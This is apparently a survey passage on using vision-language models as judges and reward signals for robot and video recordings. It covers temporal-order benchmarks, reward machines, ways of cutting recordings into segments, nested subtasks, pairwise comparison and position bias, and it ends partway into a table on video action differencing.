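*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 pairs of short videos that show the same objects and setting but differ in how events unfold. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers swap between the videos, and a model gets credit only if all four answers are right. People scored 98.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 48.2% and GPT-5 46.3%, while guessing would score 6.3%. About a third of the pairs test how events relate to each other, including their order, overlap and causes. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.3% and GPT-5 48.4%. GPT-5's overall score fell to 3.0% when the frames were shuffled, so models can't solve this test the way CLIP solved ViSTa's general problems.

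The newest test, *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, November 2026), produced much higher scores. It asked models which of two actions came first in real videos of people handling objects. Models received four or six frames, and for about half of the inputs the right answer was "unclear". In one example, the early frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and the late frames show the lamp on and the notebook open. The right answer was "unclear" because the frames don't show which action came first, but Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the lamp did.

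| Model | Right order when the frames showed it | "Unclear" when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering directly | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.9% | 26.6% |

Scores are higher than on *TimeBlind* partly because the tests differ. Qwen3-VL-8B was tested on both, and answered 65% of the individual *TimeBlind* questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and 81% of the *EvOrderBench* questions whose frames showed the order. *TimeBlind* also asks about qualities such as speed and force, and its frames were sampled at a fixed rate of one per second, whereas Feng and colleagues chose frames for *EvOrderBench* that showed the actions. The strongest models can now order two actions reliably when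 the frames show the order, but this doesn't tell us how they would do on an eight-step task.

The "unclear" answers also matter for training, because the 2017 loop discards pairs that the judge cannot compare. MiniCPM-V4.7 is nearly as good as Gemini 4 Argon at ordering actions it can see, but it would seldom answer "unclear", so few pairs would be discarded. A forced-choice test would hide this weakness and even give credit for guessing, because the models' unsupported guesses were right more often than chance.

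When the frames showed only one of the two actions, the wrong guesses also leaned toward putting that action first. It had really come first 53% of the time, while open models that named an order put it first in 52% to 88% of their answers, depending on the model. More labels from the same judge would only reinforce a consistent error like this.

Reasoning before answering helped a good deal. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's share of correct "unclear" answers by 46 percentage points when one action was missing from the frames. But it also sometimes led to mistakes. When an object was already in place in the first frame, models tended to infer that somebody had put it there first, although the question was only about actions within the recording.

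### Tracking the order outside the model

Another approach is to stop asking the model about order. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, gave that job to a reward machine, a small program with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Take the instruction "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle" in a simple grid game. The program has four states:

| State | Moves to the next state when |
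|---|---|
| 0 | The agent is at the red triangle |
| 1 | The agent is at the green triangle |
| 2 | The agent is at the blue triangle |
| 3 | Task complete |

The vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, only labels what is true in each image, such as "the agent is at the green triangle". If the agent visits the green triangle first, the program is still in state 0 and the visit doesn't count. The same image can therefore receive a reward at one point in an episode and none at another, which is impossible with a reward like CLIP's.

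Parac and Ardon compared this with two methods that give the model the whole instruction. One asks whether the task is complete, and the other asks for an estimate of progress. These are the success rates of the trained agents:

| Task | Completion | Progress | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order (grid game) | 14% | 31% | 100% |
| Pick up three boxes in order (3D game) | 20% | 21% | 74% |
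| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both (simulated robot) | 9% | 10% | 53% |

The progress method shows the model its frames in random order, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a judge that watches them in sequence. Experts also wrote the reward machines for these tests, though a language model produced equivalent ones in 114 of 120 attempts.

A further experiment shows how much the model depended on visible traces of earlier steps. In a task where the agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle, Parac and Ardon measured the correlation between the model's progress estimates and the true order of the frames. It was 0.54 in the ordinary game and rose to 0.88 when the game coloured visited objects yellow, because each image then showed what the agent had already done.

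A single wrong label can push the program into the wrong state, so the program kept a probability for every state and updated these using the model's known error rates. This raised the success rate from 59% to 98% on a task that required opening both a drawer and a window. On the locking task, the success rate was still only 53%, while perfect labels would have given 97%. Gemma was least reliable at telling whether the drawer and window were closed.

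A reward machine also enforces only the order somebody wrote into it. If its rules don't mention the bottle, the robot earns its full reward for moving the coffee can even if the bottle falls.

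## Cutting long robot recordings into segments

A judge needs enough frames to follow the order of steps, but a long recording can then exceed its context window. At four frames per second, the ten-minute Minecraft recording has 2,400 frames. At 200 visual tokens per frame, that is 480,000 tokens, nearly twice Qwen3-VL's context window. If software cuts the recording into 60 ten-second segments, the judge needs only 8,000 tokens for each.

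The best clip length for human raters depended largely on how long they took to understand what they saw. When a model is the judge, where the cuts fall and how software combines the separate judgements matter more.

### Equal lengths

The simplest method makes every segment the same length. It ignores what happens in the video, so a cut can fall in the middle of an action. If an action lasts d seconds and each segment lasts L seconds, the probability that a cut splits the action is d/L, or 1 if the action is longer than the segment. Chopping a log takes three seconds, so a cut interrupts the chopping 30% of the time with ten-second segments and 60% of the time with five-second segments. When this happens, the judge sees one segment in which the agent hits a tree and gets nothing, then another in which a log appears after hardly any work.

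Cuts also separate actions from their consequences. If an agent digs straight down and falls into lava four seconds later, cutting the recording every ten seconds has a 40% chance of putting the two events in different segments. The second segment then shows the agent in lava without showing how it got there.

Overlapping segments solve part of this problem. If neighbouring segments share three seconds, any event of three seconds or less fits entirely within at least one segment. With ten-second segments, this overlap requires about 43% more frames. The judge may also count an event in the overlap twice, and a consequence a minute later is still in a different segment.

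### Good parts of bad recordings

Cutting has a second advantage besides saving tokens. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer and put a cup inside, and a perfect observer would score two attempts like this:

| | Opening the drawer | Putting the cup inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recording B | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A judge who compares the whole recordings calls them equal, so the agent doesn't learn which drawer technique was better. If A had earned one more point, the judge would probably prefer A, and training would raise the predicted reward for all of A's steps, including the failure with the cup. The best behaviour combines A's handling of the drawer with B's handling of the cup, for a total of 7 points. Researchers call the task of assembling good behaviour from parts of different recordings the stitching problem. A judge who compares the two stages separately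 sees a difference of 3 points in each, and under the Bradley-Terry formula would choose the better one 95% of the time.

*Offline RLAIF* (Beck, 2025) tested an extreme case with a simulated pendulum that an agent has to swing up and balance. The agent learned only from 500 existing recordings of 600 steps each. In every recording, a competent controller ran for 300 steps and one that drove the pendulum downwards ran for the other 300, in random order.

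Beck's method, one of a family called Sub-Trajectory Filtered Optimization, works as follows:

1. Software cuts each recording into six segments of 100 steps and keeps every 20th frame, which leaves five images per segment.
2. GPT-4o answers two questions about each segment: whether the pendulum is pointing up, and whether it has moved from one side of the screen to the other.
3. For each question, software takes the probability that the answer is anything but "no". It adds the two probabilities to get the segment's score, with a maximum of 1.
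4. Software keeps a segment only if its score and the next segment's score are both at least 0.1.
5. The agent learns to imitate the remaining segments, and those with higher scores count for more.

The second question is needed because a single image can't show improvement. A pendulum halfway up, like a half-open door, could be moving either way. Beck argues that a vision-language model can't infer the direction from the motor commands either, because its training doesn't teach it what such commands do. The model therefore has to compare images from different times.

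| How the agent learned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating the segments that passed GPT-4o's check | 73% |
| Imitating everything | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning from the true reward (TD3+BC) | 27% |
| Imitating the whole recordings that passed GPT-4o's check | 13% |
| Training on GPT-4o's preferences between pairs of segments | 0% |

Each figure is an average over 15 training runs, with a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. The segment method's lead is convincing, but the ranking of the next three methods is uncertain.

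The poor result for whole recordings was almost inevitable because no recording was better than the others, and Beck included it mainly as an illustration. The method that scored 0% compared pairs of segments, so the experiment did not directly test preferences between whole recordings. Beck suspects that GPT-4o had trouble reasoning about two image sequences at once.

When GPT-4o answered only the question about the pendulum's position, success fell to 40%. It still received all five images, so the result shows the value of asking about change, not of sending more images.

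Success fell to 13% without the rule about the next segment. Beck introduced this rule because a failure often results from what happened just before it, and a cut can put the two in different segments. In these recordings, however, the failures came from the change of controller, so the rule may have helped for a different reason. A pendulum falling from the upright position can also cross the screen, which could let the first bad segment pass the check on movement. The rule would then catch that segment because the pendulum just hangs in the next one.

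The test also favored equal-length cuts because the controller always changed at step 300, on a segment boundary, so no segment mixed good and bad control. In real recordings, such changes rarely line up with the cuts.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, faced the same problem with twelve real robots supervised by two people. As the robots learned to recover from errors, their recordings filled up with mistakes followed by corrections. A robot that imitates such a recording in full also learns the mistakes, but discarding the recording loses the corrections. The researchers trained a model, VLAC-CUT, to divide recordings into progress, idling, actions that lead to failure, and recovery. They kept only the progress and recovery.

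After one or two rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four laboratory tasks, such as moving test tubes between racks. The full method raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on human corrections alone. Some of this advantage may come from having more data, since the full method used the same number of corrections plus the robots' own recordings.

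Even in successful recordings, some parts are more useful than others. Cao and colleagues added 12 new recordings, all successful, to 20 demonstrations of assembling a model aeroplane. A robot that imitated every action equally succeeded in 50% of attempts. When each action was weighted according to how much the predicted progress rose, the robot succeeded in 75%. On a toy car, the figures were 42% and 67%. Each percentage is based on 12 attempts, so both gaps are only three attempts.

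### Cutting where one action ends

A cut does less damage if it falls between two actions. In *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for such places in videos of people cooking, cleaning and repairing things, to turn the videos into short, labelled examples for training robots.

People's hands tend to slow down as they switch from one action to another. The team's software reconstructed each wrist's movement in three dimensions, smoothed it and cut the recording at every point where the speed was lowest within half a second. GPT-4.1 then received eight frames from each segment, with the hand's path drawn on them, and described the action.

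Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 described these single-action clips more accurately than fixed one-second pieces. Their explanation is that a one-second piece can contain parts of several actions, which makes it harder to interpret. They do not give an accuracy score for the descriptions, but they do report an indirect measure. They trained a model to reach for objects using each kind of segment, then measured how close its predicted finger movements came to the object, starting from 20 centimetres away:

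| How the team prepared the training clips | Average distance from the object |
|---|---|
| Cuts at low wrist speed, hand path drawn on the frames | 9.9 cm |
| Fixed one-second pieces | 10.5 cm |
| Cuts at low wrist speed, no hand path | 11.7 cm |

The better cuts brought the hand only 0.6 centimetres closer, compared with 1.8 centimetres for drawing the path. The cuts changed the movements that the model learned to imitate, so the difference between the first two rows may not come entirely from the descriptions.

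In a separate comparison on the full dataset, clips cut by the automatic method did better than clips built from the human annotations that came with the videos, leading to an average distance of 8.8 centimetres rather than 14.1. Li and colleagues say these annotations often described actions at the wrong level of detail or lacked exact start and end times.

Cutting a video wherever the hand slows down can split one action into many. Someone wiping a table, for example, slows down at the end of every stroke. The researchers note that software can merge such pieces once each has a description. The cutting software also handles each hand separately, so a segment that shows one complete action of the right hand may start halfway through an action of the left.

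### Good boundaries require some understanding

Wrist speed shows when a movement changes but not what the movement is for. To merge the strokes of a cloth into "wiping the table", software has to recognize that the person is wiping. This is circular, because the video is cut to help a model understand it, but the best places to cut depend on what is happening in it.

In *VOLT*, Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) tried to make robots work faster than the people who had demonstrated a task, which meant finding the parts of each demonstration that a robot could safely speed up. In one task, a robot carried a tower of loose blocks. An earlier method that measured only the complexity of the motion marked the carrying as safe to speed up, because the robot moved in a straight line, and the tower fell apart. Qwen3-VL-32B, which received the video of the whole demonstration, marked the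 carrying to stay at the original speed.

The model needed a good deal of help to place the boundaries well. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues gave it general guidelines and a few worked examples from other tasks, then trained robots on the demonstrations it had divided. In a task that involved inserting a plug into a socket, the robots succeeded this often:

| What divided the demonstrations | Success rate |
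|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B with guidelines and examples | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with guidelines only | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with a simple instruction | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with guidelines and examples | 47% |
| Nothing (original speed throughout) | 53% |

With the simple instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B still identified the right order of events but tended to end each one too early, so the robot sped up while still grasping the plug. The smaller model missed the frame in which the robot finished handling an object. Models had similar trouble locating brief events in *Moment-Video*.

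Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues recommend shortening demonstrations of about 3,000 frames by removing frames, or dividing the video into chunks, before a model identifies segment boundaries. The Minecraft recording has four times as many frames, so software would have to divide it roughly before a model could suggest good places to cut.

Cutting by usefulness, as VLAC-CUT does, is harder still, because the model has to detect when the robot loses progress. Zhai and colleagues tested this on 3,515 robot recordings with human progress labels. They measured average precision, which is high if a model gives its highest scores to the real rises (or falls) in progress. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best general-purpose model at detecting falls, but it scored 22% on falls and 94% on rises. VLAC-CUT scored 39% on falls and 96% on rises. The weakest methods scored about 9% on falls, which is probably close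 to guessing because falls were rare. A general-purpose model that cut these recordings would leave many mistakes inside segments that it marked as progress.

Cutting a recording into segments is easier when something other than the video marks the boundaries. A robot can log when its gripper closes, and Minecraft can log when an item enters the player's inventory. These signals locate some boundaries exactly, but they don't show whether the robot gripped the right object.

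### Dividing a task into nested subtasks

A model can also look for boundaries as it goes through the video, without seeing the whole recording first. Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, do this by letting a task contain subtasks, which can contain smaller ones. Suppose a robot has to move some cheese from a counter to a cabinet:

1. The model receives the task and the first frame, and describes the frame.
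2. It either estimates progress as a percentage or names a smaller subtask, such as grasping the cheese.
3. If it names a subtask, the program starts a new line of reasoning that contains only the description of the subtask and the latest frame. The model can divide this subtask again.
4. When the subtask is complete, the program returns its last frame and the description of that frame to the line of reasoning that started it, which then continues.

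The model has at most three frames in context: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the current one. It also has its own descriptions of the two earlier frames. Computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of frames, and eight times as many frames take eight times as much computation. If a model takes in all the frames together, computation grows with the square of their number, so eight times as many frames take 64 times as much.

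Schroeder and colleagues tested ROVER on 543 videos of 27 kitchen tasks in a simulator. They had inserted random movements into expert demonstrations, so many attempts went wrong and some recovered. The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro and compared ROVER with two methods that put the whole video into one context. TemporalConcat presents the frames in order, while GVL (Generative Value Learning) shuffles them because models given ordered frames tended to output steadily rising progress estimates whatever the robot did.

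For ten pick-and-place tasks, the researchers represented the same videos with 30, 60, 120 and 240 frames. They measured how often the model's description of a frame contained something false, using GPT-4.5 to check the descriptions against the simulator's records. As the number of frames increased, GVL and TemporalConcat made significantly more errors, and their progress estimates became less accurate. ROVER's results changed much less. In the standard tests, GVL and TemporalConcat were most likely to make mistakes when they had more than ten frames in context and the robot was doing something an expert would not do.

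The increase from 30 to 240 frames made the sampling denser without making the episodes longer. Extra frames can therefore worsen a judge's performance when it receives them all at once, even though they contain more evidence. ROVER also did better than the other methods in a separate test on longer tasks, which had two to four times as many actions and used 60 frames per video.

Some of the benefit came from limiting the context. With the three-frame window but no subtasks, the model matched or beat GVL on short tasks such as turning on an appliance. Dividing a task into subtasks improved results further when it had several steps.

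These comparisons may not hold for newer models. Shuffling frames had helped older models, but Zhai and colleagues found that it made Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 much worse at estimating progress from selected frames. The rank correlation between estimated and labelled progress was 0.90 for Gemini with frames in order and 0.46 with shuffled frames. For GPT-5.5, it was 0.88 and 0.40. Zhai and colleagues did not test ROVER, so its advantage over the best current way of presenting a whole video is unknown.

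Nested subtasks lose information when the model moves from one line of reasoning to another. If the robot spills juice while grasping the cheese and the last frame doesn't show the spill, the model can't take it into account when judging the next subtask. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that the model may name unnecessary or invalid subtasks, and its reasoning then no longer matches what the robot is doing.

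Subtasks can make a reward more informative even if the judge scores only single images. *RMTL* (2026) describes a robot whose reward measured how well the camera images matched a description of the finished task. The reward hardly changed for most of an attempt, because the early steps looked little like the goal. With separate descriptions for approaching, aligning and grasping, the reward rose within each stage. The robot still had to practise from easy starting positions first, because even this reward was too weak to learn from when the starting positions were random.

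### Putting the judgements back together

An agent needs one reward signal for the whole episode, so software has to combine the judgements of separate segments, most simply by adding up their scores. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, but consistent errors accumulate. Suppose the judge scores 60 segments with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of about 3.9. If the judge also scores every segment 0.1 too high, that adds 6 to the total.

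Adding up segment scores can also reward the same achievement twice. A robot that opens a drawer, closes it and opens it again gets credit for two good segments unless the judge deducts points for closing it. The total will also be high if every segment looks fine by itself, even when the order of the robot's actions ruined the result.

Progress scores avoid double counting by tying each judgement to a place in the task. Cao and colleagues use the formula

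P = (k + p) / K

where K is the number of subtasks, k is the number completed before the current one, and p is the progress within the current one, from 0 to 1. If the robot in the aeroplane example drops its screw halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks, the score falls only from 6.5/9 to 6/9.

The formula works only if finished subtasks stay finished. Suppose the second part of the model aeroplane comes off while the robot is working on the seventh. Five subtasks are still complete, so the score should be about 5/9. If the judge continues with subtask seven, the score stays at 6/9 or above and doesn't reflect the lost part. If the judge goes back to subtask two, the score drops to 1/9, which gives no credit for four subtasks that are still complete. Setting k to six could give 5/9, but only by wrongly treating subtask two as finished and subtask six as unfinished.

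The formula also depends heavily on choosing the right subtask. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues tested this on a toy car with up to ten assembly steps, using models with no training on that task. They measured the typical error in progress, in units of one subtask:

| Chooses the current subtask | Estimates progress within it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (GPT-6 Astra estimates progress on the whole task) | Not applicable | 1.58 |
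| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grana | 0.49 |
| Grana | Grana | 1.38 |

Dividing the task into subtasks reduced GPT-6 Astra's error by two thirds. GPT-6 Astra chose the right subtask 87% of the time, compared with 69% for Grana, a much smaller model trained on other robot tasks. Using Grana's estimates within each subtask instead of GPT-6 Astra's made little difference to the error, but using Grana to choose the subtask nearly tripled it.

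More subtasks create more opportunities to choose wrongly. On another toy car with up to 18 steps, GPT-6 Astra's error was 1.81 even with the formula, while Grana's was 0.26 after training on 15 labelled recordings of that task. GPT-6 Astra was also expensive. Each judgement required two requests with 32 images each, and making one judgement per second of an average recording, which lasted just under six minutes, cost about $38.

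Cao and colleagues gave the models an ordered list of subtasks, so a person had already worked out part of the task for them. This is reasonable for a model aeroplane with fixed assembly steps. But players can build a Minecraft house in many different orders, so using a fixed list could penalise a good builder for starting with the roof supports.

A second judge can combine the segments more flexibly. It receives the first judge's notes on every segment and gives an overall verdict, so it can connect digging in one segment with lava in the next. But it can't recover an event that is missing from the notes or check whether an event in them really happened. Schroeder and colleagues tested a version of this by having GPT-4.5 answer questions about events using the joined descriptions of all the frames. With descriptions from GVL or TemporalConcat, it identified nearly all the events that had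 happened, but only 20% to 50% of the events it reported were real. GPT-4.5's answers were significantly more accurate with ROVER's descriptions.

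## Judging two recordings side by side

A judge who scores recordings has to apply the same standard to each one. Comparing two recordings side by side is easier, because the judge only has to choose the better one.

Comparing recordings side by side can help when a judge's leniency changes over time. Suppose each score is the recording's true quality plus the judge's leniency at that moment and a random error. If the judge watches two recordings together, the same leniency applies to both and cancels out. If the quality gap is 0.5, leniency has a standard deviation of 1 and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, scores given at different times would put the better recording ahead 62% of the time, compared with 76% for a side-by-side comparison.

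Comparing two recordings also helps the judge notice differences. A robot that lifts a can 40 centimetres off the table may look normal until the judge sees another robot do the same job by lifting the can only 10 centimetres.

Scores and comparisons from the same model often contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini compare robot recordings, and text answers about them, in pairs and score each one from 1 to 5. In 20% of pairs, the winner of the comparison had the lower score. The comparisons agreed better with human experts than the scores did, so the team kept the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them. For example, if the comparisons rank four recordings from worst to best and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5, software replaces the 3 and the 2 with their average, 2.5, and rounds it up to 3.

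In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), by contrast, ratings of single videos overruled a pairwise comparison if they clearly favoured one video. People judged the AI-generated videos both ways. Each video had five independent ratings, which average out some of the differences in leniency between raters, so the single ratings may have been more reliable in this study.

### What the second recording costs

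A judge comparing two recordings has twice as much to watch. At four frames per second and 200 tokens per frame, two ten-minute Minecraft recordings take up 960,000 tokens. If the judge has room for only 64 frames, each recording gets 32, and the chance of catching a half-second zombie attack falls to 2.7%, from 5.3% when one recording gets all 64.

The events in the two recordings also happen at different times. If one robot grasps a can after two seconds and another after four, the frames at three seconds show one robot carrying the can and the other still reaching for it. Those frames show which robot is faster, but to compare the grips, the judge needs the two-second frame from the first recording and the four-second frame from the second. Recordings of different tasks may have no matching moments, which is one reason DeepMind's raters marked household episodes one at a time.

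A further cost is that the order in which the recordings appear can change the answer.

### Helping people compare similar recordings

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of recordings that are hard to judge because they look alike. The recordings show a simulated robot arm picking up one of six cans and putting it in a bin. In the main study, every attempt lasted at most eight seconds and succeeded, so raters had to choose between two successes.

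The researchers first had 12 people compare 36 pairs of recordings in a plain interface modelled on the one from 2017, then interviewed them. Many had trouble deciding what to value before they knew what the robot could do. One participant treated knocking a can over as a serious mistake because he assumed the robot could no longer grab it. He changed his priorities partway through, after seeing the robot push a can down and pick it up anyway. Participants also missed details, such as a can slightly hitting the table, and they couldn't see how hard the gripper pressed. Several got bored, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

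FARPLS, the labelling system that the team built in response, added four aids:

- **Keyframes.** Buttons mark moments such as the pick-up, the release and any collisions. Clicking on a moment that both recordings share makes both videos loop around it, even if it happened at different times.
- **Highlighted features.** A chart shows the feature on which a recording is furthest from the average, such as an unusually long path, along with the other recording's value.
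- **Ordering of pairs.** Raters first see pairs that cover the main kinds of behaviour, so that they can settle on their criteria early.
- **Consistency checks.** After the first 15 pairs, and then after every ten, the system repeats an earlier pair. It praises raters who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

Lyu and colleagues then had 42 new participants judge 105 different pairs each, plus ten repeats. Half used FARPLS, and half used an interface with only the two videos and a progress bar.

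| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Ease of setting criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in mental effort.

It is less clear whether the extra consistency is worth the extra time. If raters make independent mistakes and never answer "equal", giving the same answer 79% of the time implies an error rate of about 12%, and 89% implies about 6%. By that estimate, the plain interface needs about 34% more labels to distinguish a preference from chance equally well. But each FARPLS label took 39% longer, so an hour of rating would provide about as much information with either interface.

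Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A rater who always picks the faster robot is perfectly consistent but ignores every collision. The stronger argument for the aids is that they show raters things they would otherwise never consider. Of the 21 people with the plain interface, 18 had not considered the robot's power use, 14 had not considered contact force and 8 had not considered the angle of the can. Yet people in this group were no more likely than those in the FARPLS group to feel that they had missed something.

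Lyu and colleagues tested the aids together, so it is unclear which of them helped. They also didn't train a reward model on the labels to see whether the more consistent answers lead to a better robot.

### Three frames from each segment

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, replaced the human rater with Google's Gemini. Their method, PLARE, works on segments of existing robot recordings:

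1. Software picks two segments at random and takes the first, middle and last frame of each.
2. Gemini receives the six frames and a goal, such as "to open the drawer". It describes each sequence and compares the two.
3. As in RL-VLM-F, which compared single images, a second prompt has Gemini turn its comparison into a label.
4. The agent trains directly on these labels, without a reward model.

Luu and colleagues chose three frames because one showed too little of the behaviour and 30 made the requests much slower. Even with three, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours.

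The last step uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the agent's own choices in place of rewards. Each segment gets the score

S = Σ γ^t · α · log π(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the agent would choose the recorded action a_t in state s_t, γ is the discount factor and α is a constant. Training makes the preferred segment's score higher than the other's, so the agent becomes more likely to act as the robot did in the preferred segment. (Another constant adjusts the weight of the losing segment.)

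The researchers tested PLARE on four simulated tasks and compared Gemini's labels with the true preferences:

| Task | Gemini's labels that were correct | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 85% | 87% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69% | 66% | 84% |
| Slide a plate to a goal | 81% | 59% | 57% |
| Open a safe door | 70% | 71% | 85% |

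The labels for the drawer and the puck were about equally accurate, but wrong labels lowered the drawer agent's performance by 2 points and the puck agent's by 18. This may be because the mistakes about the puck were more consistent, so they did not cancel out.

Success improved by 1 to 5 points on every task when the pairs that Gemini labeled equal were left out. Each figure comes from only four training runs, so such small differences are uncertain.

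On average, PLARE succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 62% for a reward model trained on the same labels and 52% for imitating all the recordings. The gap between 70% and 62% supports skipping the reward model in this setting. It doesn't show that comparisons work better than scores, because Luu and colleagues did not ask Gemini for scores.

In Beck's pendulum experiment, training on GPT-4o's comparisons of segments never produced a successful agent. Comparisons may have worked much better on the drawer task because a single frame can show that a drawer is open but not which way a pendulum is swinging.

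### Which recording comes first

Model judges can favour a recording because of the order in which the two are shown. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI systems. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, so being shown first multiplied its odds of winning by about five.

When the researchers repeated comparisons in the same order, Gemini's answers agreed 83% to 87% of the time. Repeating a question is a poor check for order bias, because a judge can make the same biased choice every time. The researchers instead averaged the results from both orders, which gave the human edits a win rate of 37.9%.

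Papers report order effects using two different measures. One is how often a judge picks the same position after the two items swap places. The other is the difference between how often it picks the first position and how often it picks the second.

| Judge | Same position after a swap | Gap between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better item | 0% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 points |
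| Always picks the first item | 100% | 100 points |

*PlaylistEval* (2026) measured how often judges of text answers about long videos chose the same position after the two answers were swapped. The rate was 15% for Qwen3.8-Max and 22% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but 48% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 49% for Gemma-4-26B. The paper interprets the higher rates as a bias towards one position. However, a judge that guesses would reach 50% without any such bias, so the weaker models may have been unable to tell the answers apart. *AesRM* (2026) reports a rate below 20%, and about 10% on one of its tests, for a model trained to compare the visual appeal of generated videos.

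*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026), which also deals with text answers, measures how much the order of the two answers affects a judge's results. It collects eight judgements of each pair, randomly swapping the order, and counts the judge as correct only if the judge picks the better answer more often than the other. Judges that score each answer separately avoid this order effect.

Showing the two recordings in random order is the minimum precaution when training an agent. If software always put the newest agent's recording second, a judge that favours the first position would make every improvement look smaller than it was. A random order turns this bias into noise, which more labels can overcome. PLARE picks its segments at random, so any order effect is probably part of the 20% to 30% of labels that were wrong. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory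 answers removes more of these errors but doubles the number of requests.

### Two recordings in one input

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a reward model to compare recordings itself. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B and collected more than a million recordings, from 21 kinds of robot and from people doing household tasks. Many of the robot recordings show failures. Software can label a successful demonstration on the assumption that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, but nobody knows how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment. Failures can still be used in comparisons, which only require knowing that a failure is worse than a success.

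No person had to compare the recordings. Software built the pairs in three ways:

- It paired a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different scores for partial completion.
- It paired recordings of two different tasks and gave the model the instruction for one of them. The recording that matched the instruction counted as better.
- It took part of a successful recording and played some of it backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. The original counted as better.

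Robometer receives eight frames from each recording, one recording after the other. The number is fixed so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. A special token after each frame of the first recording produces estimates of progress and success, based only on the frames up to that point. Another token at the end uses both recordings to predict which is better. The training loss is the sum of the losses for progress, success and preference.

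Liang and colleagues tested the model on recordings from new scenes, some with kinds of robot that were not in the training data. For each task, the model scored failed, mediocre and successful attempts one at a time. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the scores put the attempts in order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs were in the right order.

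| Training | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.29 |
| With comparisons, but no failed recordings | 0.51 |
| With comparisons and failed recordings (the full method) | 0.64 |
| Full method, but with a separate score for each recording in a comparison | 0.33 |

Comparisons improved the ranking even without any failed recordings, and adding failures improved it further. The last row is the most direct evidence for viewing recordings together. In that version, the network reduced each recording to a single number before the Bradley-Terry formula compared them, and almost all the benefit of the comparisons disappeared. When both recordings are in one input, the network can compare frames from each, for instance to see which gripper is closer to the cup.

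The scores in this test came from single recordings, so learning to compare also made the model better at judging a recording alone. The researchers did little tuning of their training settings, though, and more might have narrowed the gap with separate scores.

Of the three kinds of pairs, the reversed recordings mattered most. Without them, Kendall's tau fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

When comparing two attempts of different quality directly, Robometer picked the better one 82.5% of the time. RL-VLM-F, using GPT-5-mini and only the last frame of each recording, did so 55.5% of the time. The difference doesn't show how much the extra frames helped, because Robometer also had special training.

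With Robometer's scores as the reward, a real robot's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% when RoboReward provided the reward. In these experiments, Robometer scored the robot's own recording without comparing it to another, so a second recording was needed only when training the reward model.

Most of Robometer's test pairs contain a clear difference in outcome, so in that respect they are easier to judge than the can example in FARPLS, where both attempts succeeded. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed and tested 27 robot reward models, including Robometer. It found that the best models ranked whole recordings well enough to select good ones, but none signalled when the camera view needed to judge a pair was missing, whereas a person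 could answer "can't tell".

### Finding the same moment in both recordings

A preference doesn't show what the judge noticed. *Video Action Differencing* (Burgess, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly, with 549 pairs of videos of people performing the same action, such as a squat, a dive, a piano exercise or a surgical knot. Annotators worked from fixed lists of differences that matter for skill, drawn up with help from experts and coaching material. They labelled 4,469 differences, about eight per pair. When a second annotator checked a quarter of the pairs, the two annotators disagreed about the direction of a difference only 2% of the time.

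In the simpler version of the test, the model receives a statement such as "the squat is deeper" and picks the video it fits better. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Easy actions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
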